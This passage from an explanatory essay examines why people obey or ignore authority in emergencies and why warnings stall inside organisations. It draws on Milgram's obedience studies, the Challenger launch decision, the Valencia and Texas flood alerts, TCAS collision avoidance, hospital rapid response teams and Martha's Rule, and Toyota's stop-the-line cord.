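Participants already had a strong reason to stop, because the man in the other room was demanding to be let out. Once the experimenters disagreed, they could stop without defying authority as a whole. This doesn't necessarily mean that people become more cautious when authorities disagree. In the South Tower, the same freedom meant that someone who had seen the fireball could follow the police and leave, while someone with a report to finish could follow the loudspeaker and stay.

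When the experimenter gave orders by telephone, some participants gave weaker shocks than he had asked for and assured him that they were following instructions. Lindell and Perry would expect this, since the power to punish works only while someone is checking. Recorded or remote voices can still empty a station, but the passengers in Newcastle had little reason to resist the announcements. People who are unsure what to do may welcome an instruction from a loudspeaker, but an unwelcome order is more likely to be followed if the person giving it is in the room.

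The refusing actors had a similar effect to the dissenter in Asch's experiments. The first stopped at 150 volts and the second at 210, and nearly all participants eventually refused too. People find it easier to disobey when someone else has done so first, which may be one reason colleagues who headed for the stairs in the South Tower took others with them.

### How far can Milgram's results be trusted?

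Milgram's participants had to decide whether to hurt someone else, while a person who obeys an order to stay in a burning building risks their own life, so we can't assume the same percentages apply. The groups were also small. None of the 20 participants gave the final shock when the experimenters disagreed, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

Critics have long doubted that participants believed in the shocks. In 2019, Gina Perry and colleagues reported from Milgram's archived records that people who thought the man was really in pain were more likely to stop. Perry had also found that the experimenter sometimes departed from his script and pressed people harder than Milgram's published account suggests. Both findings imply that the standard account overstates how readily people obey an order to do serious harm. Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Perry combined 21 versions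 of the experiment in 2014 and found that about 44% of participants had gone to the end, well below the 65% figure.

Researchers also disagree about why people continued. The psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that participants cooperated because they believed in the scientific project, and that few were simply obeying. The experimenter's four scripted prompts began with a request to continue and ended with "You have no other choice, you must go on." In Jerry Burger's partial replication, nobody who heard the last prompt continued.

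That comparison is biased against the last prompt, because only people who had already resisted three others heard it. But Alex Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney later ran an experiment with a much milder task, in which different people got different prompts, and they also found that a bare order worked worst. This supports Mileti and Sorensen's view that the public seldom obeys emergency instructions blindly. It also suggests that officials who order a mandatory evacuation should explain why it is necessary.

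Later researchers have repeated parts of Milgram's experiment. Burger (2009) stopped everyone at 150 volts to spare them distress, since most of Milgram's participants who passed that point had gone to the end. He found that 70% were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% in the most similar version of Milgram's experiment. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) found that 90% of participants pressed all ten buttons. French researchers staged the experiment as a television game show. 81% of contestants went to the end, but only two out of seven did when the host left the stage.

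The influence of refusing peers has replicated less well. In one of Burger's conditions, participants first saw another person refuse at 90 volts, and 63% were still ready to continue past 150, close to the 70% who continued without such an example. This suggests that a single early objector may have little effect. It doesn't contradict Milgram's result, because Milgram used two refusers and Burger used one, who stopped before the man in the other room had begun to protest.

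### Why is one wrong instruction worse than many wrong guesses?

Suppose 100 households must each decide whether to leave a building, and each has an independent 20% chance of choosing wrongly. On average, 20 households will choose wrongly, and the chance that 50 or more will do so is less than one in a billion.

Now suppose all 100 households follow one official, who is wrong 5% of the time. The average number that make the wrong choice falls from 20 to 5, but the mistakes all happen in one emergency out of 20, when every household makes the wrong choice.

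This concentration is dangerous because help is limited. Firefighters and neighbours may reach 20 households that should have left, but probably not 100. The staircase may also carry a few latecomers, but not the whole building at once. An official who is more accurate than the residents can therefore reduce the average number of deaths and still make a catastrophe more likely.

A wrong instruction to stay also hides the evidence against it. If people decide for themselves, some will leave, and others may see them go and wonder why. If everyone stays because an official told them to, their calm, like the copied calm in the earlier example, doesn't show whether the fire is dangerous. The official may take it as a sign that the advice is working.

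However, one official can correct everyone's mistake at once, which 20 scattered households can't do for each other. Suppose the official who is wrong 5% of the time notices the mistake soon enough, on average, for 80 of the 100 households to get out. The average number left in danger then falls from five to one. Halving the official's error rate without correcting the remaining mistakes would reduce it only to 2.5. An organisation that gives safety instructions may therefore gain more from learning to reverse wrong instructions quickly than from trying to make fewer mistakes.

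### What should an official instruction contain?

The National Academies say people are more likely to act promptly and appropriately on a warning that tells them what to do, when to do it, which places are affected, what the hazard could do to them and who is sending the message. The second South Tower announcement left people to judge whether conditions on their floor justified leaving, but they had no way of knowing which conditions would. An instruction such as "Leave now by the nearest stairs" would have been shorter and more useful.

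The source also has to be credible, and people are right to ask what an official knows that they don't. Whoever made the first announcement spoke from a command station in the lobby, while people at the upper windows could see the fire. If the announcement would have been the same whether or not another plane was coming, it was no evidence about that danger. It was still useful evidence about the North Tower fire, which staff had some reason to think would not spread to the South Tower. People often treat an official's reassurance as covering every danger, even when the official has considered only one.

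People decide faster when their sources agree, so building staff, the police and emergency call operators should share what they know and give the same advice. At Grenfell, though, the commanders and operators agreed for most of the night, and their advice was wrong. Someone who hears the same instruction from three officials should remember that all three may be repeating one protocol.

The National Academies also cite advice that officials should state the facts about a hazard with confidence and certainty, even when the facts are ambiguous. Hesitant warnings do cause delay, but the statement that the South Tower was secure was confident and turned out to be wrong. It would be safer for officials to sound certain about what people should do and admit what is still unknown. For example, the staff could have said: "There is a fire in the other tower. We don't yet know how serious it is. Come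 down to the lobby and wait inside." This would have kept people away from the debris without claiming that the building was safe.

People also need to hear promptly when the advice changes, and why. The National Academies recommend explaining any change since the previous message, because people may disregard a source they suspect of withholding part of the truth. Before an emergency, somebody should decide who can withdraw the advice, what evidence would make them do so and how the new instruction will reach everyone. Residents can also learn in advance which signs mean they should leave without waiting to be told. Standard stay-put advice tells them to leave if smoke or heat enters their own flat, but by then the staircase may be full of smoke. Fire on the outside of the building would be an earlier sign.

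## Why do warnings stall inside organisations?

Officials can warn the public only if somebody tells them about the danger, and the people who notice it first are often several levels below anyone who can act. A warning can stall in three ways. The person who sees the danger may keep quiet. They may speak up, but their listeners may decide that the danger isn't serious enough. Or everyone may agree that it is serious but do nothing, because nobody believes they have the authority to act.

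All three look the same from outside because no alarm sounds. Telling them apart requires evidence of what people said and thought at the time. Few organisations have left as much of this evidence as NASA and its contractor did after the space shuttle Challenger was lost.

### The night before the Challenger launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each booster was a stack of segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them, the second as a backup. Morton Thiokol made the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work.

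The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, reconstructed the evening before the launch from testimony. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight hot gas had got past the primary O-ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected that flight's recovered boosters, found the grease between the rings blackened. He feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in the fraction of a second after ignition, and compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack.

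At 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers explained this to NASA managers in a conference call. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran its booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch either.

The managers from Marshall objected. George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, replied that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said the rule might delay the launch until April.

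Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer in private, and the break lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch again, using a sketch and photographs, and gave up when they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers (Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins) decided to recommend launching without polling the engineers.

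They reasoned that the primary O-ring could survive three times the worst damage seen so far, and that the secondary O-ring would seal if the primary failed. But NASA had officially classed the joint as having no backup since 1982.

### What did the engineers have to prove?

Thiokol's charts covered earlier damage and the effects of cold, but none compared damage with temperature for every flight. Someone on the call pointed out that a launch at 75°F had also leaked gas. Boisjoly answered that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse, but he couldn't quantify his concern when asked.

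The managers were comparing only the flights with damage. When the Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights, it found O-ring damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. This figure overstates the evidence a little, because the Commission could choose the dividing line after seeing the data.

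A clearer comparison of damage against temperature would probably have helped, but the engineers had an afternoon to prepare. NASA and Thiokol had had a year since the cold flight, and the Commission faulted both organisations for never doing the analysis. Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, argues that one good graph of damage against temperature would have stopped the launch. According to the Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation*, the engineers had tried to get the temperatures of the earlier flights but did not have them, and Tufte's graph mixes air temperatures with O-ring temperatures.

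A better graph might still have failed because of what the engineers had to prove. Before a launch, Thiokol normally had to satisfy NASA that its boosters were ready, but that night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved that the seals would fail, because most of them worked. Even on the flight that was lost, five of the six joints of this type held.

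Suppose NASA would rather delay 100 flights than lose one crew. It should then delay a launch whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 in 100. Requiring proof of disaster instead raises that threshold close to certainty, so an engineer who thinks the chance is 1 in 10 will lose the argument.

### Who was never told?

Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, were above Marshall in the chain of command. Neither they nor the launch director, Gene Thomas, knew that Thiokol had objected to the launch.

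They could easily have known. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, decided not to alert Aldrich that evening, although his deputy had advised him to. At about 11:30 p.m. he and Mulloy called Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters, but apparently didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the O-rings were a matter for his own level of management, and that his level had resolved it.

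At about 5 a.m. Mulloy told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and then settled it. Lucas later said he would have objected to the launch if he had known that almost all of the company's engineers opposed it. Thomas also said he would not have launched. Both said this after seven people had died, when it was easy to say. Still, Mulloy did not give Lucas the most useful evidence, that the people who knew the joint best disagreed with the recommendation.

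The same thing had happened a year earlier. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page briefing at Marshall described low temperature as making a leak more likely. The issue reached headquarters as a single page that did not mention temperature.

### Pressure or habit?

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for nine years and came to doubt that NASA's managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. She argues in *Risk in the rules*, in Times Higher Education, that the supposed violations were consistent with NASA's rules and that the Commission was mistaken.

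Vaughan calls her explanation the normalisation of deviance. Engineers had not expected any O-ring damage. When they first found it, they analysed it, concluded that the joint had a margin of safety, and flew again. After the shuttle came back, they treated that amount of damage as normal and judged the next case against it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how each repair seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

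A run of safe flights is weak evidence of safety, though. If every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 0.96²⁴, or about 38%.

Much of the evidence supports Vaughan. The Thiokol engineers who opposed the launch had themselves assessed the O-rings as acceptable before earlier flights. In July 1985 Mulloy placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, then waived it for six flights in a row and again for Challenger's last. NASA's managers were also willing to delay a launch. They had called one off the day before the disaster because of crosswinds, which they had a rule for, but they had no rule for the temperature of a joint.

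Two other facts are harder for her account to explain. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, and the Commission found that Marshall hadn't, so at least one lapse broke the rules. Some engineers had also stopped regarding the damage as normal. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order", and in October another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report with the word "HELP!"

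Habit also can't easily explain why Thiokol reversed itself in half an hour without running any new tests. Several engineers and managers described pressure. Lund said that he had never heard such comments from Marshall before, and Boisjoly felt that NASA was making Thiokol prove the launch unsafe. But Mason testified that the remarks made little difference to him, and Hardy thought the discussion was much like many earlier ones.

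The two explanations seem to fit different periods. Gradual acceptance explains why NASA was still flying with a joint it knew was faulty, and why Mulloy could think of the problem as routine. Customer pressure better explains what happened in Utah between 10:30 and 11 p.m.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) adopted Vaughan's phrase, but in a chapter she largely wrote, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, so it is not independent support. The history of the foam is separate evidence, since foam had come off the same part of the tank on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence, and the shuttle had returned each time.

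### Why do employees keep quiet?

When Thiokol announced its new recommendation, Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody answered. Boisjoly testified that managers had a right to overrule an engineer, so he saw no point in doing more than he already had. Ebeling had believed for weeks that the company should stop shipping motors, but he said he had not voiced this concern "to the right people."

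In an influential 2000 paper on such silence, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that managers often fear negative feedback and assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Managers who think this way keep decisions to themselves and ask few questions, and employees come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. The paper presented a theory and contained no new data.

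In a 2003 follow-up, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. Their most common reason was fear that others would see them negatively. This resembles the fear of looking foolish that may have kept students in their seats as the room filled with smoke. But the 85% includes anyone who had felt this way even once in their career, and 40 people are too few to show how many concerns employees in general withhold.

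James Detert and Amy Edmondson looked for the beliefs behind silence. In research published in 2011, they began with interviews at a large technology company, checked what they found with open-ended questions to people in other workplaces, and then developed survey scales in two further studies. They identified five beliefs that people tend to take for granted:

- the boss feels attached to the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally;
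- you need solid data or a solution before you speak;
- you shouldn't go over your boss's head;
- you shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of others;
- speaking up will harm your career.

People who held these beliefs more strongly reported more silence, even after Detert and Edmondson controlled for other influences. If the beliefs cause the silence, employees may stay quiet even under a new, friendly boss, because they bring the beliefs with them from earlier jobs.

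The belief that people need solid data before speaking up is especially harmful for warnings, because early evidence of a danger is rarely solid. Boisjoly spoke up without such data, and his listeners then faulted him for lacking it.

Larger reviews support this. In 2017 Lance Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples, with more than 22,000 people, and found that employees share more information where they feel psychologically safe, meaning they don't expect to suffer for risks such as admitting a mistake or asking a question. In 2021 Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan combined earlier studies of speaking up and of silence, and found that feeling safe was more closely related to not withholding concerns, while believing that one could make a difference was more closely related to raising them. An employee who makes plenty of suggestions can therefore still withhold a serious concern.

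Nearly all of this research relies on self-reports, and most of it can't separate cause from effect. For example, people may feel safer because they spoke up and got a good response. There is strong evidence that silence is correlated with fear and a sense of futility, but it is less certain how much an organisation would reduce silence by making people feel safer.

Even modest reluctance to report concerns has large effects in a tall hierarchy. If concerns have to go through three managers, and each passes on 80% of those he hears, only about half will reach the top.

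### Two public warnings that came late

In a public emergency, the people who detect a hazard usually can't warn the public directly. Mileti and Peek (2000) explain in *The social psychology of public response to warnings* that these people notify officials, who decide whether the danger justifies a warning, what it should advise and how to send it. Floods in Spain and Texas show how long this can take.

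On 29 October 2024, floods struck the Spanish region of Valencia. Ara Balears' *DANA in the Valencian Country* puts the deaths from the storm at 228. According to a chronology by MITECO (2024), Spain's environment ministry, the state weather agency phoned the regional civil protection service at 7:31 a.m. to report a red warning for part of the province. Although the ministry belongs to the central government, which has blamed the regional government, it describes the call as a routine daily one.

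The regional emergency committee began meeting at 5 p.m. Ara reports that emergency operators received 2,438 calls over the next hour. The committee could send a message to every mobile phone in an area through a system called ES-Alert, but it did not do so until 8:11 p.m., hours after people had begun to die.

Evidence of what happened in between comes mainly from witnesses in a criminal investigation, whose accounts no trial has tested. Jorge Suárez, the region's deputy director of emergencies, testified that he proposed an alert between 5:10 and 5:15 p.m. and again at 5:38, according to Ara's *Salomé Pradas and the Fire Chief stopped the ES-Alert dispatch*. He said that a message was ready at 6:38 p.m. but that Salomé Pradas, the regional minister in charge of emergencies, and two other officials halted it because they wanted to tell the mayors first. Ara reports that, by his account,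 Pradas also doubted she had the legal power to confine people to their homes and asked for softer wording.

A technician testified that Pradas had told staff to send nothing until she authorised it, according to Ara's *A technician, regarding the DANA alert*. TodoAlicante (2025) reports that organisers set up a video call for the mayors, but nobody joined.

If these accounts are right, the legal doubt should not have caused much delay. An alert that advises people to go upstairs doesn't force anyone to go, so officials could have sent the advice while lawyers considered the order.

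Other testimony makes the delay look less like one person's decision. Officials were watching a reservoir they thought might fail, and technicians did not tell them that a ravine elsewhere, the Poio, had been overflowing since 6 p.m. When they learned of it at about 7 p.m., they decided to widen the alert to the whole province, which meant more discussion. It is hard to say how many people an earlier alert would have saved, because accounts differ on which area it would have covered. Ara reports that the first message was meant for towns below the reservoir, not those along the Poio, whereas a witness quoted in Diari València's *Head of Civil Protection Confirms Central Government Requested Es-Alert for DANA* recalled a plan that covered the wider area south of the city.

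The investigating judge believes the damage was unavoidable but the deaths could have been prevented, according to La Marea (2025). This is her reason for investigating, not a verdict. La Marea also repeats a newspaper's unproven allegation that Pradas waited for the regional president, Carlos Mazón, to arrive before sending the alert.

In the early hours of 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River rose rapidly and flooded Kerr County, Texas, killing more than 100 people there, including 27 campers and counsellors at a summer camp. The Texas Tribune reports that the manager of a riverside inn rang the emergency number at 2:52 a.m. to warn of "a big flood coming". The National Weather Service declared a flash flood emergency, its most serious flood alert, at about 4:04 a.m.

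At 4:22 a firefighter asked over the radio whether the county could use CodeRED, which phones and texts residents, to tell people in Hunt to find higher ground. The dispatcher told him to stand by because a supervisor would have to approve it. KSAT (2025), a San Antonio television station, obtained the recording.

The county sheriff told state legislators that the supervisor approved the request within a minute and that the alert went out at 5:01. KSAT has found no record of any alert before 5:34. If the sheriff is right about the approval, the need for permission caused little of the delay by itself, and the half hour or more that followed remains unexplained.

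| | Valencia, 29 October 2024 | Kerr County, 4 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First clear signal | 7:31 a.m., call about the red weather warning | 2:52 a.m., emergency call from the inn |
| First known request to warn | About 5:10 p.m. (testimony) | 4:22 a.m. (recording) |
| Alert reaches phones | 8:11 p.m. | 5:01 a.m. (sheriff) or 5:34 a.m. (earliest record KSAT found) |
| Time from request to alert | About 3 hours | 39 or 72 minutes |

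The county's two top emergency officials testified that they were asleep as the river rose, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). In Valencia, the responsible officials were in the same meeting for three hours before the alert went out, but they had not settled beforehand who would send an alert, on what evidence and in what words.

Official findings on Kerr County are limited. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) covers the forecasters but not the county's decisions. Scripps News reports that the review found communication had broken down between the weather service and local officials.

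The Eaton and Palisades fires killed more than 30 people in Los Angeles County in January 2025. An outside review blamed late evacuation warnings on a lack of resources and outdated policies, according to the Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025). The policies "created ambiguity around evacuation authority and responsibilities", according to the review, as quoted by California Insider.

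### Which failure was it?

In Utah, the engineers spoke up, but their managers and customer discounted what they said. The managers then failed to pass the disagreement upward, so the people at the top of NASA didn't hear about it. In Valencia, if the testimony is accurate, officials had accepted the danger by the time they drafted a message, and some of the remaining delay came because they were unsure who could send it and what it could order. The recording from Kerr County shows that a dispatcher didn't feel free to send an alert alone, but it doesn't show whether anyone doubted the firefighter.

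It matters which failure an organisation has, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. Suppose a worker who notices a danger has a 60% chance of reporting it, the manager has a 60% chance of believing the report, and someone then has a 60% chance of feeling entitled to act. The warning would lead to action about 22% of the time. If every worker spoke up, that would rise only to 36%.

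One of these failures can also cause another. Someone whose warning was ignored last year may not bother to give one this year, and a later investigator will find an employee who said nothing. Managers who receive few warnings should check what happened to the last people who gave a warning before concluding that all is well.

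## How do organisations give people and machines the authority to sound the alarm?

In Kerr County, a dispatcher waited for a supervisor before warning people about the flood. An organisation can avoid this delay by deciding beforehand who may act and on what evidence. This is called delegated authority, and it gives a junior person, an outsider or a device the right to decide, stop or warn.

Delegating authority can also remove embarrassment. Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, points out that someone who writes a cautious rule for other people, at a distance and long before any emergency, doesn't look frightened. The people who follow the rule needn't look frightened either. She suggests that university police can keep students out of a dormitory without seeming nervous because they are following a protocol and would be in trouble with their superiors if they ignored it.

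A duty can change the decision completely. On the earlier figures, someone who dreads embarrassment as much as losing an hour should leave a building if the chance of fire is above 1 in 3,200. Now suppose a rule requires him to leave when the alarm sounds. Leaving no longer embarrasses him and costs only the 5 minutes it takes, and if he stays he gets a reprimand that he dislikes as much as losing 30 minutes. If C is the cost of leaving, L the loss from staying in a real fire and R the reprimand, he should leave whenever

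p > (C − R)/L.

C is 5 and R is 30, so the right-hand side is negative. He leaves even if he is certain there is no fire.

But a duty makes people follow a rule just as effectively when the rule is wrong. The stay-put advice at Grenfell was also a rule written at a distance, and senior officers kept to it after the evidence no longer supported it. Someone writing a rule is free from embarrassment but knows nothing about the particular fire. Grace herself sees no reason to expect an institution's alarms to track real danger better than ordinary people's judgement does.

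Organisations have tried several designs.

| Scheme | Who may act | Trigger | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | A device, which instructs the pilots | A predicted collision, usually less than a minute away | The pilots, if obeying would endanger the aircraft, but not the controller |
| Hospital emergency team | Any member of the ward staff | Fixed limits for pulse, breathing and other signs, or serious worry | Nobody can block the call |
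| Martha's Rule | Patients, families, carers and staff | Worry that a patient is getting worse and staff aren't responding | Nobody can block the call, but clinicians decide on treatment |
| Toyota's cord | Any worker on the assembly line | Any problem the worker can't fix in time | The team leader, by fixing the problem before the line stops |
| Offshore stop-work authority | Anyone on the rig | Imminent danger | One designated person decides when work resumes |
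| NASA's technical authority | Engineers and safety officials outside the project | A departure from technical requirements, or too much risk | The head of NASA |

### A device that outranks the controller

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks signals from nearby aircraft. If it predicts a collision, it issues an instruction to climb, descend or level off. When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend", an arrangement that depends on both crews obeying.

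On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Almost at once, their onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb. The copilot pointed this out, but the crew kept descending. The cargo crew also descended, following their own TCAS. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

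German investigators found that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The danger was already known from January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board came close to colliding after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. The UN's aviation agency clarified the rule in November 2003. IATA, the airlines' association, now tells pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss regulator FOCA, describes the same duty.

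Ranking the device above the controller makes sense even if the device's instructions are no better than the controller's. The controller may not know which instruction the other crew has just received from its device, so even a sensible instruction from the controller can send both aircraft the same way. If one pilot in ten followed the controller when the instructions conflicted, 19% of pairs would include at least one pilot who did.

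Pilots don't always comply, even with a clear rule. Researchers at EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, used radar to check how pilots responded to 1,176 TCAS instructions. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) reports that only 38% of aircraft were climbing or descending at the required rate eight seconds after the instruction, and 55% after twelve seconds.

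The 38% is partly an artefact of the test. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when TCAS instructs the crew to climb at the same rate. The standard allows them five seconds to react, and reversing the descent takes about six more at the acceleration the researchers assume. A pilot who took the full five seconds and then flew the manoeuvre perfectly would therefore still fail the test at eight seconds.

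Their alternative method, which allows for this, counts 55% of responses as correct at eight seconds and another 31% as weak, meaning that the aircraft was moving the right way but too slowly. So about 86% of crews were at least trying to obey. Crews did worse than average on instructions to climb or descend, following no more than a third correctly by either method's count.

Pilots give a similar account. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not followed* summarises a joint EUROCONTROL and IATA survey in which 3,800 pilots from 95 countries reported not following 15% of instructions. The main reason, given in 45% of these cases, was that the crew could see the other aircraft. But a crew can be looking at the wrong aircraft, and it is hard to judge another plane's height by eye.

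Many instructions also turn out to be unnecessary. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) explains that TCAS may predict a collision when two aircraft are climbing and descending quickly towards neighbouring levels, even though the controller has separated them correctly. TCAS then instructs the pilot to level off, and two-thirds of all instructions were of this kind. A pilot may learn from such cases that the device raises the alarm too easily.

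Pilots also get little practice at following these instructions. Drozdowski and Michalski counted one instruction per 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every nine years. This lack of practice may explain the weak responses better than disobedience does, although the radar study didn't examine the reasons for them.

Ignoring the device can be dangerous. EUROCONTROL reviewed 90 cases in which aircraft came too close. In two of the seven most serious, a crew hadn't followed the device's instruction and only luck prevented a collision. Airbus has responded with one function that reduces the number of instructions in busy airspace and another that helps crews follow them.

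### The right to call for help in a hospital

On a traditional ward, a nurse who is worried about a patient tells a junior doctor, who may tell a senior one, and the warning can fail to reach the senior doctor. In 1990, a hospital in Sydney introduced a medical emergency team that a nurse could call directly. Many hospitals have since introduced similar teams, called rapid response teams.

The usual criteria for calling include a pulse below 40 or above 140, a systolic blood pressure below 90, very slow or fast breathing, and a sudden drop in consciousness. A nurse who sees one of these signs can call without diagnosing the patient or arguing that the patient is in danger. Most lists also let staff call because they are seriously worried about a patient. This removes the demand for solid data that keeps many employees quiet, but staff must again rely on their own judgement and risk looking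 foolish.

The largest randomised test of hospital emergency teams was the MERIT trial, which Ken Hillman and colleagues published in 2005. Twelve of the 23 Australian hospitals introduced an emergency team, and the other 11 carried on as before. The new teams got 8.7 calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 for the existing cardiac arrest teams in the other hospitals. Yet the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with the new teams and 5.9 in the others, a difference that chance could easily produce.

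One reason may be that staff often didn't call. Staff had called the team beforehand for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. If a call prevents a third of bad outcomes, calling for 30% of patients would prevent only about 10% of them, and the trial was too small to detect that reliably. The trial therefore tested the effect of a hospital announcing a right to call more than the effect of staff using it.

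Later observational research is more encouraging. In 2015, Ritesh Maharaj and colleagues combined 29 studies and found that hospitals with rapid response systems had about 13% lower mortality among adults and about a third fewer cardiac arrests. Most of these studies compared hospitals before and after introducing the systems, so some of the improvement may have come from other advances in care.

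In a 2012 study of an Australian health service, Bill Shearer and colleagues found that about 42% of unstable patients didn't get the response that the protocol required. Most of the staff involved knew that the patient met the criteria for that response, and most were worried. In interviews, staff mainly gave social and cultural reasons for not calling for help, which better monitors would do little to change.

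### Letting the family call

Martha Mills died in an English hospital in 2021, aged 13. She had developed sepsis after a cycling accident, and staff did not act on her family's worries. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Her parents, Merope Mills and Paul Laity, campaigned for what became Martha's Rule, which lets patients, families and staff ask for an urgent review by a different team.

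A patient's relative has an advantage over a nurse because the relative doesn't work for the doctor she is questioning. She also knows how the patient normally looks and talks. But she may not know which changes matter, and she may fear that complaining will make the patient's care worse.

The number of calls is growing. According to NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es*, people made 19,177 calls between September 2024 and July 2026. The 1,678 calls in July were a monthly record, averaging about one call every four days at each of the 221 hospital sites that now have the scheme.

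The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026) breaks down the total. Families and carers made 72% of the calls. About 30% of calls concerned an acutely deteriorating patient, 749 led to a transfer to intensive or other specialist care, and 2,683 led to some other change in treatment. There were about 26 calls for each transfer. If each call took a clinician an hour to review, that would be about 26 hours of work per transfer, which seems worthwhile if even a few of those patients would otherwise have died.

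Some calls were useful even when staff found no acute deterioration. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) reports that 2,951 of the 12,301 calls up to February 2026 led staff to deal with clinical problems such as late medication or tests. These figures support Martha's mother's statement that people are not overusing the process (quoted in NHS England, 2026).

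Hospital staff made 1,781 of those calls. They already had the authority to speak to their colleagues, so each call suggests that doing so had failed or that they expected it to fail. Martha's parents see the staff calls as evidence that hierarchy and some doctors' resistance to being challenged affect care every day.

Acute deterioration was the issue in 61% of staff calls but about 28% of other calls. Staff are better at recognising deterioration, which probably explains much of the gap. They may also wait to call until they are nearly sure. If so, the 61% is partly a bad sign, because they aren't calling about patients who are less obviously ill.

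These figures don't measure how many patients the rule has saved, since doctors would have moved some of them to intensive care anyway. The National Institute for Health and Care Research is funding a larger evaluation, and NIHR's *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation* lists as an open question whether the rule reduces deterioration. People also have to know about the rule to use it. In a September 2025 survey that NHS England describes, 32% of the public knew about it, and people with higher education were four times as likely to know as others.

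### Stopping the line

A worker on a Toyota assembly line who finds a fault, or can't finish a task in time, pulls a cord. A light comes on and a team leader walks over. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that workstation, then stops unless the two of them have fixed the problem and the team leader has cancelled the call.

In Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, a worker pulled the cord to call for help nearly a dozen times per shift on average. Typically, one of these pulls stopped the line. Pulling the cord this often makes it routine, so it doesn't take much courage. And because most pulls don't stop the line, workers can ask for help before they know how serious a problem is.

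Other companies have copied the cord without getting the same behaviour. In a press comparison from the 2000s that management writers often repeat, workers at Georgetown pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, and those at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled it twice a week. The Georgetown figure is hard to reconcile with Mishina's, since even 100 workers each pulling the cord a dozen times per shift would pass 2,000 pulls in two shifts. The exact ratio therefore means little, but unless the Ford plant had almost no problems, two pulls a week suggests that its workers didn't think they could really use the cord.

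Many dangerous industries give workers a similar right, called stop-work authority. US rules for offshore drilling now require it. Anyone who sees an imminent danger may stop the job without fear of reprisal, and one designated person decides when it can resume.

The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had stop-work authority before the rules required it. On 20 April 2010, they tested whether the well was sealed and got pressure readings that should have shown them it wasn't. They accepted an explanation that made the readings seem harmless and carried on. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 people. US government investigators listed the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings as a contributing cause.

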